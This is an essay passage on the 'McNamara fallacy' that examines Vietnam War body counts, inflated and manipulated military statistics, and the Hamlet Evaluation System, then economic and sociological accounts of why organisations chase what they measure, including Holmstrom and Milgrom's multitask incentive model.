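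Alex Shimkin, who worked for *Newsweek* in Saigon, noticed the ratio. He and Kevin Buckley, the magazine's bureau chief, spent months checking military records and interviewing officials and villagers. In *Pacification's Deadly Price*, Buckley (1972) reports that the division sent 8,000 infantrymen into the countryside but they rarely met the enemy, so it relied heavily on artillery, helicopters and 3,381 air strikes by fighter-bombers. The hospital in Ben Tre, the capital of the province where most of the operation took place, treated 1,882 civilians for war wounds during the months of the operation. Viet Cong fire had wounded 451 of them, and American or allied fire had wounded the other 1,431. In March, when the division claimed more than 3,000 enemy dead, the hospital admitted 25 civilians wounded by the Viet Cong and 343 wounded by American or allied fire.

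MACV confirmed the ratio of kills to weapons but said it could not substantiate the claim that a considerable proportion of the dead were civilians. Its spokesman argued that many guerrillas had no firearms of their own, and an officer of the division said soldiers had shot the Viet Cong before they could reach their weapons. Buckley called the first explanation false and the second implausible, because he had found overwhelming evidence that nearly all the Viet Cong were well armed. Major Edwin Deagle, who served in the division, analysed its records and found that one of its ten infantry battalions accounted for 40 percent of the captured weapons. This also counts against MACV's answer, because if the enemy had been short of rifles, every battalion should have had trouble finding them.

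A soldier who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant" had offered another explanation in a letter to Westmoreland in May 1970. He wrote that commanders were always demanding a big body count and that troops killed civilians to supply it. To explain the missing weapons, they said the weapons had been destroyed by bullets or had fallen into a canal or paddy. He pointed out that many of the canals and all the paddies were dry in the dry season, so the general must have known this was made up. The army never investigated his claims, but Turse later found several of the division's officers and men who supported them.

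Nobody knows how many civilians died. An American official with long experience in the delta told Buckley that if 10,899 people had been killed, at least 5,000 were noncombatants. The army's Inspector General, in a review that stayed secret for years, estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties, a figure that may include the wounded. Either estimate would mean that a large part of the count of enemy dead was false, even if all 10,899 deaths were real.

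Despite the missing weapons, Ewell's superiors gave him command of the largest American combat force in Vietnam in April 1969. General Creighton Abrams, who had succeeded Westmoreland, called the division's performance "magnificent". The division's magazine boasted that its body count for March was the highest of any American division in the war.

After the war, Ewell and his former chief of staff, Ira Hunt, wrote a book on their methods for the army, *Sharpening the Combat Edge* (1974). In the preface, they say that analysing data on the battlefield seemed to bring sizable increases "in both overall performance and efficiency", though they could not always determine which factors had made the operations go so well. Their claim is plausible if efficiency means enemy dead per American killed, since the division reported a ratio of seventy-six to one in March 1969, compared with the army's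 historical average of about ten to one. But if the desired result was a delta whose farmers were alive and willing to support the Saigon government, much of what they counted as output worked against it.

They rejected the charge that they had been obsessed with the body count, and Hunt told Turse in 2006 that he could not believe soldiers would shoot innocent civilians just to increase it. Speedy Express also succeeded by another official measure. According to Buckley, the share of the province under Viet Cong control fell from 45 to 24 percent, and officials said they had pacified 120,000 people. Some of that gain came from emptying villages. One elder told Buckley that his village had 5,000 people before 1969 and none in 1970.

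### What the generals thought

Kinnard, the officer who remembered the remark about brigade commanders, had also been chief of operations analysis in a section of MACV headquarters. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held command in Vietnam, promising them anonymity, and published the results in *The War Managers* in 1977. Jones (2026) reports that 64 percent, about 111 men, completed it. Of these, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated". On the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American or allied death, 55 percent chose the answer that it was a misleading device for estimating progress.

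Writers often add that only 2 percent of the generals considered the body count a valid way to measure progress, as Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier do in *Big Data* (2013). In a group of this size, that is two men. The majority's answer has also been reported as stronger than it was. The wording on the form was "often inflated", but in his obituary Kinnard says that 61 percent called the count "grossly exaggerated". A general who thought most units added a tenth to their figures could have chosen "often inflated" without thinking the whole system was a fraud.

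History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reproduces written comments from the questionnaires. One general shuddered to think how many soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. Another wrote that many commanders made false reports to keep their commands.

The answers came after the American withdrawal, when it was easier to admit such things, and more than a third of the generals did not reply. But those who did had received the reports, and some had demanded them, so they had little to gain by calling them false.

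### Whether the totals were wrong

*The War in Numbers* argues that the United States may not have greatly overestimated the number of enemy soldiers it killed, because the soldiers it never counted may have been at least as numerous as the people it counted falsely. American artillery and aircraft killed many soldiers in places that nobody inspected afterwards, the communists often carried their dead away, and disease must have killed many more. After the war, the Vietnamese government put communist losses at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. These round numbers cover the whole war, so they can't confirm the American figure of 851,000 killed in action between 1965 and 1972, but they don't obviously contradict it.

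War on the Rocks published a similar judgment, that the total at headquarters was probably wrong by no more than 15 or 20 percent, but for a different reason. It said the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where officers assessed deaths more carefully and conservatively than infantry patrols did. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that people usually could not inspect the places that artillery and bombs had hit.

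A total that is right because its errors cancel out is still a bad guide to action. Suppose that one battalion's artillery kills 100 enemy soldiers in a forest, where nobody finds them, and another battalion kills 100 farmers and reports them as Viet Cong. The army's total of enemy dead is right, but if the army promotes officers and chooses tactics based on their reports, it will promote the second commander and teach his methods to others.

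Thomas Thayer, who analysed data on the war at the Pentagon and later published much of it in *War Without Fronts*, identified a more basic problem. He concluded that the communists largely set the pace of the fighting. Their losses rose when they attacked and fell when they avoided battle. The enemy therefore partly controlled *L* in the crossover arithmetic. If losses became too heavy, communist commanders could fight less until they had replaced their men.

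In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, more than twenty American and South Vietnamese battalions fought a Viet Cong division near the Cambodian border and reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on it. The American general in charge was very pleased. But after the first week of November the Viet Cong refused to fight and withdrew towards their bases in Cambodia, and they came back when the Americans left.

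### The dispute over who counted as the enemy

Attrition also required a figure for how many enemies remained. Intelligence officers kept a list of known enemy units and their estimated strength, called the order of battle. In 1967 MACV and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) quarrelled over its total, disputing both the evidence and who should be on the list.

Since 1966 the list had included four categories, and their estimates varied greatly in quality.

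| Category | January 1966 estimate | In the total from October 1967? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular combat troops | 79,600 | Yes |
| Support troops, such as transport and medical units | 16,911 | Yes |
| Irregulars (full-time guerrillas and part-time village militias) | 103,573 | Guerrillas only |
| Political cadres and administrators | 39,175 | No |
| Total | 239,259 | |

The figure in the first line was based on a serious study of enemy units, though it was probably too low. The figures for irregulars and political cadres were based on almost no study. The figure for political cadres stayed at exactly 39,175 until October 1967, and the figure for irregulars changed only once.

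By May 1967 MACV's own intelligence chief, Joseph McChristian, had prepared better estimates of Viet Cong strength. They would have roughly doubled the count of political cadres and raised the counts of guerrillas and militias by more than half. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change. At conferences that summer, the CIA pressed for higher numbers, relying largely on the work of its analyst Sam Adams. He had compared captured documents with official estimates and concluded that there were perhaps twice as many Viet Cong as the army thought. The evidence pointed to a total well over 400,000, but MACV had told the press 297,000. McChristian's successor, Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a figure higher than the one the press already had.

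MACV solved the problem by dropping categories from its count of enemy forces. The total was 295,840 in September. In October MACV raised its figures for guerrillas and support troops but no longer counted the militias or the political cadres, so the total fell by about 60,000, to 235,852.

The change made sense if the aim was to estimate what force could overrun an American base, since many of the militia were part-time and poorly armed and could not have attacked a city. But they laid mines and booby traps, which killed many Americans, and the political cadres collected taxes and ran villages. They were probably the most important people on the list for judging what stood between the Saigon government and control of the countryside. Better counting could not have settled the right total, because it depended on what the Americans were trying to achieve.

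MACV did not apply its categories consistently. It stopped counting militia as part of the enemy's strength, but still included dead militiamen in the body count it subtracted from that strength. Suppose the enemy had 200,000 soldiers and 100,000 militia, and Americans killed 20,000 of each in a year. The 40,000 dead would be 13 percent of the whole force but 20 percent of the soldiers alone, so leaving out the militia would make the enemy seem much closer to collapse.

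The preference for low numbers also affected the categories that stayed on the list. In August 1967 Davidson told his officers that the figure for combat strength, and particularly for guerrillas, "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced that enemy strength really was falling. On 31 January 1968, as the communists began the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on cities across South Vietnam, the order of battle listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July MACV put the true January figure at 93,501. *The War in Numbers* suggests that MACV's officers might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously if they had admitted earlier that these forces were growing.

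### What a count of bodies left out

Even perfect counts of dead and living soldiers would have left out much of what decided the war. At Attleboro the Americans could estimate the damage to a Viet Cong division, but the Viet Cong's hold on the surrounding villages depended on a political organisation that survived the battle. No one could tell from the count whether a farmer whose son had died in an air strike was now more willing to help the insurgents.

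Some of this was measurable, and the army did try to measure it. Daddis criticises historians who treat the body count as its only measure. MACV's monthly reports covered weapons losses, air sorties, road security and much else, and from 1967 officials also rated the security of individual hamlets. Daddis argues that officers collected too much data without asking how well it reflected progress or connecting it to their strategic aims. He borrows the political scientist Scott Gartner's idea of a "dominant indicator", the central measure an organisation relies on when it has more information than people can take in. For many combat units, that indicator was the ratio of enemy to friendly dead.

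American forces had also come to judge their success by enemy dead in the Korean War, which McNamara had nothing to do with. In a 1995 article, "Body Counts and 'Success' in the Vietnam and Korean Wars", Gartner and Marissa Myers found that this happened after the fighting stopped being mainly about ground and turned into attrition.

One story about McNamara appears in almost every account of the fallacy. Edward Lansdale, an air force general and specialist in counterinsurgency, sees a list of what McNamara plans to measure and tells him that he has left out an "x-factor", the feelings of the Vietnamese people. In the best-known version, McNamara pencils it in, then erases it because he can't measure it. The story matches Yankelovich's four steps almost too well. It comes from Lansdale, a critic of the way the war was run, and retellings differ on what McNamara did with the pencil.

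The journalist David Halberstam tells the other story in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972). On a visit to Danang in 1965, McNamara listened to a marine colonel describe the local situation, then interrupted to restate it in numbers. The colonel caught on and gave the rest of his briefing in percentages. McNamara later called him one of the finest officers he had ever met. Halberstam writes that Jack Raymond, a *New York Times* reporter, laughed so hard that he had to leave the tent. Raymond was probably Halberstam's source.

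## Whether the count set the aim of the war or the aim set the count

The stories about the pencil and the colonel suggest that McNamara trusted numbers too much, but they don't explain why the army fought a war of attrition. The popular explanation is that it could count the dead. OUPblog introduces an interview with Daddis in roughly these terms, saying that McNamara's "whiz kids" emphasised body counts over vaguer signs of morale and popular support. Davidson, the MACV intelligence chief, argued the reverse in his history of the war. Attrition was part of the strategy, and "to obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted".

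Whether the aim or the count came first matters for the dispute over Ellul. If commanders chose attrition for their own reasons and then looked for a way to track its progress, someone chose the goal, as Ellul's critics say someone always does. The goal came from measurement only if counting led commanders to attrition.

### Westmoreland's plans of 1965

In June 1965 the South Vietnamese army seemed close to collapse, and Westmoreland asked for a force that came to 44 American and allied battalions. According to Daddis (2019), in *Planning for a War in Paradise*, Westmoreland wanted to protect the population from large enemy units and from guerrillas and assassins. He thought only the South Vietnamese could succeed against the guerrillas, so he wanted the Americans mainly to fight the large units. In September he told his commanders that the ultimate aim was to pacify the country by destroying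 the Viet Cong while rebuilding the government's administration.

On 2 July, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked Major General Andrew Goodpaster to plan more intensive operations. The historian John Prados writes in The VVA Veteran that the result may have been the closest thing the United States had to an explicit strategy for the war, and that the strategy was attrition.

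John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, sent Goodpaster some questions the same day and suggested that "winning" meant showing the Viet Cong that they could not win. He had already tried to state the war's aims in a memorandum that March. *American Goals* (2017), a course handout, gives his weights: 70 percent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 percent to keep South Vietnam out of Chinese control, and 10 percent to let its people enjoy a better and freer life. These percentages are as arbitrary as the value of *k* in the library example, but they show that at least one senior official was thinking about ends. Killing the enemy was not one of those ends, since heavy losses were a means of persuading the other side to give up.

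Events also pushed the army towards large battles. In November 1965 American troops fought North Vietnamese regulars in the Ia Drang valley of the Central Highlands, where three enemy regiments had gathered. The North's leader, Le Duan, and his commander in the South also wanted large battles. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 8*, pacification had a low priority that year because of the size of the fighting, the air war against the North and the disarray of the Saigon government.

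Plans and memoranda contain only the reasons people were willing to write down, so a preference for countable results could have influenced the planners without being recorded. But the recorded reasons are enough to explain the aim. An army that faced enemy regiments in the highlands and could not follow them into Laos or North Vietnam would have had to fight them whether or not anyone counted the bodies.

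### Six goals at Honolulu

McNaughton and William Bundy, of the State Department, drafted the goals that Westmoreland took home from the Honolulu conference in February 1966. They listed attrition last.

| Goal for 1966 | Target |
|---|---|
| Population living in secure areas | From 50 to 60 percent |
| Critical roads and railways open | From 20 to 50 percent |
| Enemy base areas destroyed | Up by 30 points, to about 50 percent |
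| Defence of the bases, towns and food-producing areas the government held | All of them |
| Pacified population in high-priority areas | 235,000 more people |
| Enemy losses | At least as high as the enemy's capacity to replace them |

If officials had wanted the easiest aim to count, attrition would have been a strange choice. Someone can drive a road to find out whether it is open, but the attrition goal depended on enemy losses and replacements, and headquarters could only estimate both. Most of the other goals also had figures, so the existence of a number can't explain why attrition came to dominate.

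American troops could, however, pursue attrition without South Vietnamese help, though it turned out to depend on the enemy's willingness to fight. To pacify a village they needed honest South Vietnamese officials who would stay, and Westmoreland could only urge Saigon to provide them. Pacification was also vaguer than its target suggested. In March the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, asked Johnson "to define exactly what we mean by pacification".

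Scholars disagree about how far attrition displaced the other goals. The political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that the instructions given at the Honolulu conference made attrition the primary operational objective. Daddis thinks the conference endorsed the broader plan of 1965, and the historian Erik Villard argues in HistoryNet that Westmoreland never pursued attrition alone. Both sides could be right, because a general can have several aims while his battalions spend most of their time on one of them.

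### The war in the villages

In the summer of 1965, near Phu Bai in the north of South Vietnam, the marines began to station squads of about 14 men in villages alongside the local militia. The squads lived there and patrolled at night. Lieutenant General Victor Krulak, who commanded the marines in the Pacific, wanted to put this work ahead of battles in the hills. He based part of his case on the official casualty figures. He calculated that year that, at the current ratio of deaths, reducing the enemy's manpower by a fifth would take about 175,000 American and South Vietnamese lives.

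Westmoreland answered in his memoirs that he didn't have enough troops to put a squad in every village. Vietnam had some 12,000 hamlets, so squads of 14 would have taken about 168,000 riflemen, far more than the Americans ever had there. His critics reply that the marines could have started with a few districts and spread outwards. Two of them, Max Boot and John Nagl, say that he neglected a programme that was working. *Reconsidering American Strategy in Vietnam* describes their complaints but calls their picture of him flawed.

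An army staff study, *PROVN* (1966), also put the villages first. It warned that even with the best possible programme, few of its writers could expect to see a viable, independent South Vietnam. The Honolulu goals ran only to the end of the year, so commanders had a reason to prefer quick results. Quick results tend to be easier to count, but being quick is not the same as being countable, and Krulak used a count to argue against attrition.

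### What the Pentagon's analysts found

Alain Enthoven, an economist from the RAND Corporation, ran the Systems Analysis office in McNamara's department, which compared weapons and forces by their costs and effects. According to the LBJ Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), he worked at the Pentagon from 1960 and became an assistant secretary in 1965. From January 1967 his office published a regular report on the war and sent about 350 copies to readers at the White House, the CIA, MACV and elsewhere. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints every article from the report.

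In May 1967 the analysts asked whether the enemy could control his losses. They took 56 detailed accounts of firefights from 1966 and sorted them by how the fighting began. In 7 the enemy fired on troops landing by helicopter, in 17 he attacked an American perimeter, and in 13 he ambushed or surrounded a moving unit. In another 7 the Americans walked into an enemy position without knowing its strength. The enemy had the advantage of surprise in these 44 fights, or 79 percent of the total. The Americans clearly had it in 8.

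Military writers had chosen these fights because they made good stories, so the fights were not a random sample. One of the writers, S. L. A. Marshall, had also made claims about the Second World War that many historians now doubt. But an army study of different battles found that the enemy started 88 percent of the fights. The analysts then looked at reports on 77 American operations, which claimed 9,458 enemy killed or captured. They could classify only 3,215 of these losses, about a third, and 62 percent of those occurred in fights that the enemy sought.

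The analysts concluded, as Thayer later did, that the enemy could limit his losses by fighting less and that attrition would then fail. They asked whether MACV's emphasis on attrition was "practical or wise".

Their next test, in September 1968, compared monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968. The number of enemy attacks accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in enemy deaths and 87 percent of the variation in American deaths. The number of large American and allied operations accounted for almost none of either. The fighting in the first half of 1968 probably raised the correlations between attacks and deaths, since both rose sharply during the Tet Offensive and a few extreme months can produce a high correlation.

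The army staff objected that a side that uses its initiative to avoid combat is only trying to stay on the battlefield, not to dominate it. They also said the comparison was unfair, because a large operation counted once whether it led to one fight or a dozen, while every enemy attack counted separately. The second objection is a good one. The first reveals a familiar problem, because the analysts had also picked a proxy. They had wanted "manageable and meaningful indicators" of initiative and had settled on control over casualties. The analysts answered that the enemy needed to control his casualties to outlast the Americans in a long guerrilla war, which is a reason for the proxy besides convenience.

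Later work partly confirmed the first study and partly qualified it. In a new sample of 68 fights from 1966 to 1968, the enemy started 68 percent, and those fights accounted for 77 percent of enemy deaths. But in January 1970 the analysts found that the Americans had gained moderate control over both sides' losses since the 1968 offensives.

MACV saw things differently. In an assessment at the end of 1967, which appears in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 c*, officers credited better intelligence with letting them frequently pre-empt the enemy's initiatives. So one part of the Defense Department used counting to promote attrition, while another used it to show that attrition probably could not work.

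### McNamara's doubts

McNamara doubted the strategy within months of Honolulu. In *Actions Recommended for Vietnam, October 14, 1966*, McNamara (1966) told Johnson that the military campaign had gone somewhat better than he expected. But he saw no sign that enemy morale was about to break, despite losses he put at more than 60,000 men a year, and he believed the enemy could more than replace them. Pacification had, if anything, gone backward. He blamed corruption and apathy among South Vietnamese officials, and wrote that the Americans could not do the job for them.

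The following spring Westmoreland asked for about 200,000 more troops, and Enthoven worked out for McNamara what they might achieve. He wrote in May 1967 that, on the most optimistic assumptions, they would raise enemy losses to about 400 a week more than the enemy could sustain, which in theory would wipe out its forces in ten years.

On 19 May McNamara sent Johnson a draft memorandum that recommended no more than 30,000 extra troops and a reduction in the bombing of the North. He warned that the sight of a superpower killing or seriously injuring 1,000 noncombatants a week to force a small country to submit was not a pretty one. He also proposed a narrower aim, writing that the American commitment was only to let the people of South Vietnam determine their own future and would end if the country stopped helping itself. The Joint Chiefs objected strongly. Johnson gave Westmoreland far fewer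 troops than he wanted but did not adopt the narrower aim, and McNamara left office in February 1968.

These memoranda don't fit the last two steps of the McNamara fallacy. McNamara did not presume that enemy morale or Saigon's corruption was unimportant, or deny that they existed. But he had helped build the system that collected the numbers, and he kept most of his doubts from the public.

In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), McNamara defends the body count but admits that it failed. He writes that the Americans needed to know the enemy's losses because one of Westmoreland's objectives was to reach the crossover point. He argues that although some things can't be quantified, people ought to count what they can, including deaths in a war of attrition. He grants that the reports were often misleading and that he and the Joint Chiefs monitored progress very badly. McNamara had an obvious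 interest in this account, which presents the count as a means of carrying out someone else's strategy. But the dates support him on the order of events, because Westmoreland's plans and the Goodpaster study came before the Honolulu target.

### Too much analysis or too little

In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith went further, arguing that the war suffered from too little analysis rather than too much. They said that Systems Analysis had no prominent role in the war and that nobody in Washington regularly tested whether the strategy could work. The president and his advisers wanted candid assessments but would not accept the friction with the military that these would cause.

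This argument is convenient for two former Pentagon analysts, and the record partly contradicts it. By May 1967 their office had sent hundreds of readers an explanation of why attrition would probably fail. Another study might not have changed anything if the obstacle was that Johnson did not want a fight with his generals.

Harry Summers, an army colonel, argued in *On Strategy* (1982) that systems analysis was suited to preparing for war, such as choosing which weapons to buy, but not to conducting one. A buyer of aircraft can compare prices for the same desired result, but officials disagreed about what result they wanted in Vietnam, and comparing costs could not settle that. The historian Martin van Creveld argued in *Command in War* (1985) that American headquarters demanded more information than anyone could use.

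Daddis largely reconciles these views. He complains that officers collected too much data but adds that few of them looked in it for meaningful trends, so there could be too much counting and too little analysis at once. He writes that data collection had become "an end unto itself". This is a different displacement from the one in the popular story, because gathering figures for their own sake is not the same as trying to kill more people.

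### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The Hamlet Evaluation System shows that American officials did not simply measure whatever was easy. In late 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a better way to follow pacification, and MACV introduced the system in January 1967. Each month, the American adviser in each district graded as many of its hamlets as he could. There were more than 12,000 hamlets in all.

The adviser graded each hamlet on a worksheet with 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, including Viet Cong raids, the survival of the Viet Cong's political organisation and the strength of the local defence. The other nine concerned development, such as schools, clinics, local government and the economy. For each indicator, the adviser compared the hamlet with printed descriptions and gave it a letter from A, the best, to E. The average of the 18 letters became the hamlet's grade. Hamlets under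 Viet Cong control got a V. Officials called the people in A, B and C hamlets "relatively secure".

The averaging could hide what officials most wanted to know. Suppose a hamlet gets a D on all nine security indicators, because the Viet Cong tax it at night, and a B on all nine development indicators, because it has a new school and clinic. With A worth 5 points and E worth 1, its average is 3, a C, so everyone in it counts as relatively secure.

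The percentages could also rise without anything improving. If half of a district's 10,000 people lived in secure hamlets and shelling drove 3,000 of the rest into a camp beside the district town, the secure share would rise from 50 to 80 percent, even though the refugees might like the government less.

The Simulmatics Corporation, a contractor that reviewed the hamlet system in 1968, found it broadly sound for following trends, though advisers often graded hamlets they had not recently seen. In 1970 officials replaced the general descriptions with more specific questions and had a computer in Saigon combine the answers, so that advisers could not easily steer a grade. They also sent Vietnamese interviewers to find out what villagers thought. By then it was hard to accuse the Americans of ignoring intangibles. The hamlet system alone produced an average of 90,000 pages a month, according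 to History News Network.

Officials began grading hamlets to track their progress in winning over the countryside, but raising the grades then became a narrower aim of its own. In November 1968 the Americans and the Saigon government launched a three-month campaign to raise about 1,000 contested hamlets to at least a C. The quickest way to do that is to choose hamlets that are already close to a C, where a platoon of militia may be enough to raise the grade.

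In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found a worse effect in the later version, which led to bombing that increased Viet Cong activity. The computer rounded its scores to whole letters, so hamlets with almost identical scores could receive different grades, and the Americans bombed those just below a cut-off more than those just above it. Because rounding was practically the only difference between these hamlets, Dell and Querubin could isolate the effect of the bombing.

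Reviewers have drawn opposite lessons. A contributor to Small Wars Journal recommended a similar system for Afghanistan, to give commanders a better sense of the war's intangible side. *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable 2012), a RAND Corporation study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, concludes that headquarters should not assess such wars mainly by adding up numbers from widely separated places. It proposes "contextual assessment", in which local commanders explain their own situation and each higher level keeps the explanations. An adviser could then report that the Viet Cong tax his C hamlet at night. Someone in Washington would still have to decide how much that mattered, and the report would be harder to put on a chart.

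### Where killing became the aim

MACV headquarters received more than 180 measures, as War on the Rocks reports, and relied less on the body count than the units in the field did. Westmoreland asked in his memoirs how else anyone could measure progress without front lines. A battalion commander could not see the effect on American reputation, to which McNaughton had assigned 70 percent of the war's aim, and he might leave before it was clear whether a pacified village would stay pacified. But he knew his own body count and his rivals', and his superiors constantly asked about them.

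Daddis writes that MACV never agreed on where the main threat lay, so it never told its officers how to rank their tasks. Combat operations, he writes, settled on searching, clearing and providing security "almost by default". When Abrams took over in 1968, he said that population security was a better measure of success than the body count. But he did not revise MACV's measures, and he praised Ewell's division the following spring. Officers could still succeed by pursuing the old aim after he had changed the stated one.

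The evidence that the United States adopted attrition because it could count the dead is therefore weak. Westmoreland and his superiors had military and political reasons for the strategy in 1965, and McNamara and his analysts later used counts to argue against it. The evidence is much stronger that counting changed the aim of the units that did the fighting. Body counts decided their commanders' promotions, and the commanders had no agreed way to weigh the counts against anything else. Many of them came to treat killing as the purpose of the war rather than a means to end it.

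## Why organisations and people come to pursue what is counted

A battalion commander in Vietnam could have had several reasons to chase a high body count. His superiors in Saigon could not see his district, and they would accept a number as a report. He probably wanted a promotion. He may have stopped noticing the difference between dead enemies and progress in the war, or he may have come to want a high count for its own sake, much as a golfer wants a low score.

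Such commanders look alike from outside. But if the generals had stopped promoting officers for their body counts, a merely ambitious commander would soon have lost interest in the counts, while one who had come to care about the count itself might have kept chasing it until he went home. Historians, economists, accounting researchers and philosophers have studied these motives separately, mostly in peacetime.

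### Answering to strangers

Theodore Porter, an American historian of science, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". An engineer with secure authority can justify a dam on her own judgement, but one suspected of doing favours for local politicians needs a reason that hostile strangers can check, which a calculation by fixed rules provides.

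His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. The Flood Control Act of 1936 made federal help conditional on a project's benefits exceeding its costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival federal agencies attacked the Corps's projects, and Porter argues that this pressure led the engineers to replace loose economic estimates with detailed, uniform rules. French state engineers of the nineteenth century also calculated the benefits of canals and railways, and were at least as good at mathematics. But they belonged to a prestigious corps that outsiders found hard to challenge, so they could rely more on their own judgement.

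On this account, officials rely on numbers because their authority is weak, and a taste for science has little to do with it. That fits MACV's refusal in 1967 to accept an estimate of enemy strength higher than the one the press already had. But MACV's officers were still using their discretion when they dropped whole categories from the count, where few outsiders would look for it.

Porter's evidence comes from a handful of historical cases and mainly explains why officials produce numbers. Officials might also start to aim at those numbers. For example, an engineer who wants Congress to approve a dam can put a price on the flood damage it will prevent, but not on the valley it will submerge. He therefore has a reason to propose the dams whose benefits are easiest to price, even if he thinks others would do more good.

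His calculation also needs a common unit. In their 1998 article "Commensuration as a Social Process", the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the word commensuration for putting unlike things on one scale. Prices, rankings and cost-benefit ratios all do this. The official in the library example did it when he decided that a child at the reading hour was worth *k* loans. Espeland and Stevens point out that a common scale makes complicated choices manageable, and that people tend to stop discussing whatever they leave off it.

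People can resist commensuration by refusing to let something be valued on a common scale. Espeland studied a plan to build the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell Yavapai reservation. The Yavapai would not sell because they did not think money could replace their land. The government dropped the dam in 1981, after the Yavapai had fought it for years.

Law schools found their rankings hard to ignore. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) retells what Espeland and Michael Sauder found after the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools. Before the rankings, some schools trained academic lawyers, some trained corporate lawyers, and others worked mainly for their local communities. The ranking depends mostly on the grades and test scores of new students and on how many graduates find jobs. When a school took in more local students with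 weaker scores, it fell in the ranking, and its donations and applications then dropped sharply. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools have since given up their original missions.

A dean might have cared about the local community as much as ever, but she needed donors and applicants who lived far away and knew the school only by its rank. That gave her a reason to pursue a higher rank, even though nobody at the magazine that published the rankings ordered her to.

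### Why the best bonus can be zero

Economists were long puzzled that many employers pay fixed wages even when they could easily reward output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) offered an explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for one part makes people work harder at it but draws their effort away from the others. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and clear writing, which the tests did not cover.

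Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker cares how much he works in total but not which task he works on, and that he is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, he will therefore divide that amount however his employer asks.

Suppose a mechanic works 10 hours a day in a repair shop. He divides them between repairing machines, which the shop can count, and training an apprentice, which it can't. Let the value of his day to the shop be the square root of the hours he spends on repairs plus the square root of the hours spent on training. Each extra hour on a task then adds less than the one before. The first hour of repairs adds 1 to the value of the day, and the tenth adds about 0.16.

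If he spends 5 hours on repairs and 5 with the apprentice, the value of his day is √5 + √5, or about 4.47, the most that 10 hours can produce. The shop then offers him a bonus of one penny for each hour's worth of repairs. He has no other reason to prefer either task, so he spends all 10 hours on repairs, and the value of his day falls to √10, or about 3.16. A bigger bonus would not change how he divides his day, because he already spends all of it on repairs.

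A bonus might also persuade him to work longer. But if he does only repairs, he would have to work 20 hours, twice as long as before, to make his day worth the same 4.47 as it was without a bonus. The shop would also have to pay the bonus. So the best bonus is zero, even though the shop can count repairs exactly and the mechanic would respond to the money.

The extreme result depends on the mechanic's indifference between the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for cases in which he is not indifferent. When the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, it reduces to

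*bonus* = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *s* is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an extra hour of either is worth £20. If each added hour of repairs takes a full hour from training, the best bonus is zero. If it takes half an hour, because the mechanic enjoys teaching and gives it up reluctantly, the best bonus is £10. And if doing more repairs makes training easier, so that he does a quarter of an hour more of it, the best bonus is £25.

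Employers can also divide the tasks between jobs. Suppose the shop has two mechanics, and the value of a day is the square root of the total hours they spend on repairs plus the square root of the total hours they spend on training. If each divides his day evenly, each task gets 10 hours and the day is worth √10 + √10, or about 6.32. If one mechanic does only repairs and the other only training, each task still gets 10 hours and the value is the same. The shop could then pay the repairer a bonus without taking time from training. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend grouping the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. This works only for tasks that can be separated, and a surgeon, for example, can't keep the quick part of an operation and hand the careful part to a colleague.

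Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with evidence about contracts. Contracts for remodelling a house rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, though delays are common and dates are easy to check, because the owner can't easily measure care and courtesy. Rewards for finishing on time are common in commercial building, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. Franchisees of fast-food chains keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that the company wants its managers to look after the restaurant as well as the sales. These patterns fit the theory, but firms chose the contracts themselves, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of a bonus on any given worker.

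Experiments have given mixed results. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found conditions in which people on piece rates, who earn more for each item they finish, did more and better work than people on a fixed wage. They suggest that workers do not know how closely the employer can check quality, and take the piece rate as a sign that he can check it well. The effect might not last long once workers discover that nobody checks.

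Customer surveys create a similar problem, because customers can rate only what they notice right away. A driver knows at once whether the mechanic was friendly, but she may not know for months whether he fixed the brakes properly. Many businesses use such surveys to set bonuses, and Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) describes research on whether the surveys lead staff to put friendliness ahead of technical quality.

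The mechanic in the example still knows that training matters and that he is neglecting it. If the bonus ended, he would go back to dividing his day as the shop asked.

### Taking the measure for the thing

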